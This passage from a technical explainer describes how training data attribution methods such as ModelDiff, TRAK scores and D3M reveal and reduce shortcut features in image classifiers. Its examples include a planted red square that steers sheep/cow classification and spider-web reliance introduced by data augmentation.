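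Their most useful example involves a feature missing from the test image. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of training images with sheep. The model then often classified sheep without the square as cows. An ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap of such a mistake mainly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the square, because the image didn't contain one. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

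Bacha and George then varied the proportion of training images with the square. As the proportion rose, the network recognised fewer sheep without the square, and the heatmaps gave the square more weight. This is good evidence that the method responds to the strength of a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is conspicuous, artificial and in a fixed place. A natural correlate such as pasture would be more spread out and harder to recognise in a noisy heatmap.

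The score does not estimate how the model would differ if an image were removed from its training data. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, an overview by the software project quanda, lists methods that look for images the model treats as similar separately from methods that estimate the effect of removal. A highlighted square is therefore a reason to retrain without the squares, which would be easy in this case.

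### Spider webs, yellow birds and faces

Attributions for single test images can also produce a dataset-level explanation. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses them to find features that networks trained one way rely on and networks trained another way do not. It computes a datamodel for every test image under both training methods and scales each to length 1. Each entry of a datamodel corresponds to a particular training image, so the two datamodels for a test image can be compared directly, even if the networks have nothing else in common.

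For each test image, they then subtract from one datamodel the part it shares with the other:

r = θ_A − (θ_A · θ_B) θ_B

Suppose the training set has only two images, a spider on a wall and a spider on a web. For some test image, method A gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and method B gives them weights of 1 and 0. The dot product of the two weight vectors is 0.6, so r is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which contains only A's reliance on the web image.

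Principal component analysis, which Neuhaus and colleagues applied to class scores, then finds the patterns that recur in r across all the test images. For each pattern, Shah and colleagues looked at the test images that matched it best and guessed what those images had in common. They then added that feature to other pictures to test the guess. The table shows the change in the average probability of the class, in percentage points.

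| Training methods compared | Feature added | Class | Change with A | Change with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with, B without random crops and flips | Spider web | Spider | +11 | +1 |
| A with, B without random crops and flips | Yellow dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| A with, B without ImageNet pre-training | Yellow square | Landbird | −4 | +12 |
| A with, B without ImageNet pre-training | Human face | Landbird | +4 | −1 |
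| A with larger, B with smaller learning rate | Two rectangles | Truck | +2 | +7 |

Random crops and flips, a standard way of varying the training images, raised accuracy from 81 to 89 per cent but made the networks rely more on webs, possibly because a crop can cut out the spider and leave only the web, still labelled "spider". Pre-training on ImageNet reduced the networks' reliance on yellow and introduced a smaller reliance on faces. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

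Adding the features confirms the guesses about what affects the probability, but an increase of 11 points does not show that a web alone can trigger "spider". ModelDiff also subtracts whatever the two training methods share, so it would miss a reliance on webs that was equally strong in both. The method is therefore better suited to examining a change to a training recipe than to finding every shortcut in a dataset.

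The original version used datamodels, which required training a large number of networks. Park and colleagues later used TRAK scores instead, which worked equally well and reduced the computation by a factor of at least 100.

### Deleting images to change what a classifier uses

If particular training images cause a bias, removing them should reduce it. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) looks for the images that most reduce a classifier's accuracy on a group it classifies poorly, such as waterbirds on land, and leaves them out of training. The method removes only a small number of images, while balancing the groups can require discarding much of the dataset. It doesn't require group labels for the training set, but it does need a poorly classified group to target.

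This works only if a few images contribute disproportionately to the problem. In the worked example with the faint object, every typical image contributes equally to the scene weight. Deleting a tenth of all images lowers the weight only to 0.50, while including each exception twice, which affects the same number of images, lowers it to 0.37.

Moayeri and colleagues in effect reweighted real photographs this way. They reduced the spurious gap by training further on pictures such as otters on land. They chose the pictures by the activations of spurious neurons, not by attribution, so someone had to identify those neurons first.

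Anyone who removes or reweights images also needs to check for other shortcuts. If the remaining photographs contain another easy cue, retraining without the attributed images could make the model rely on it more, as resampling did with UrbanCars.
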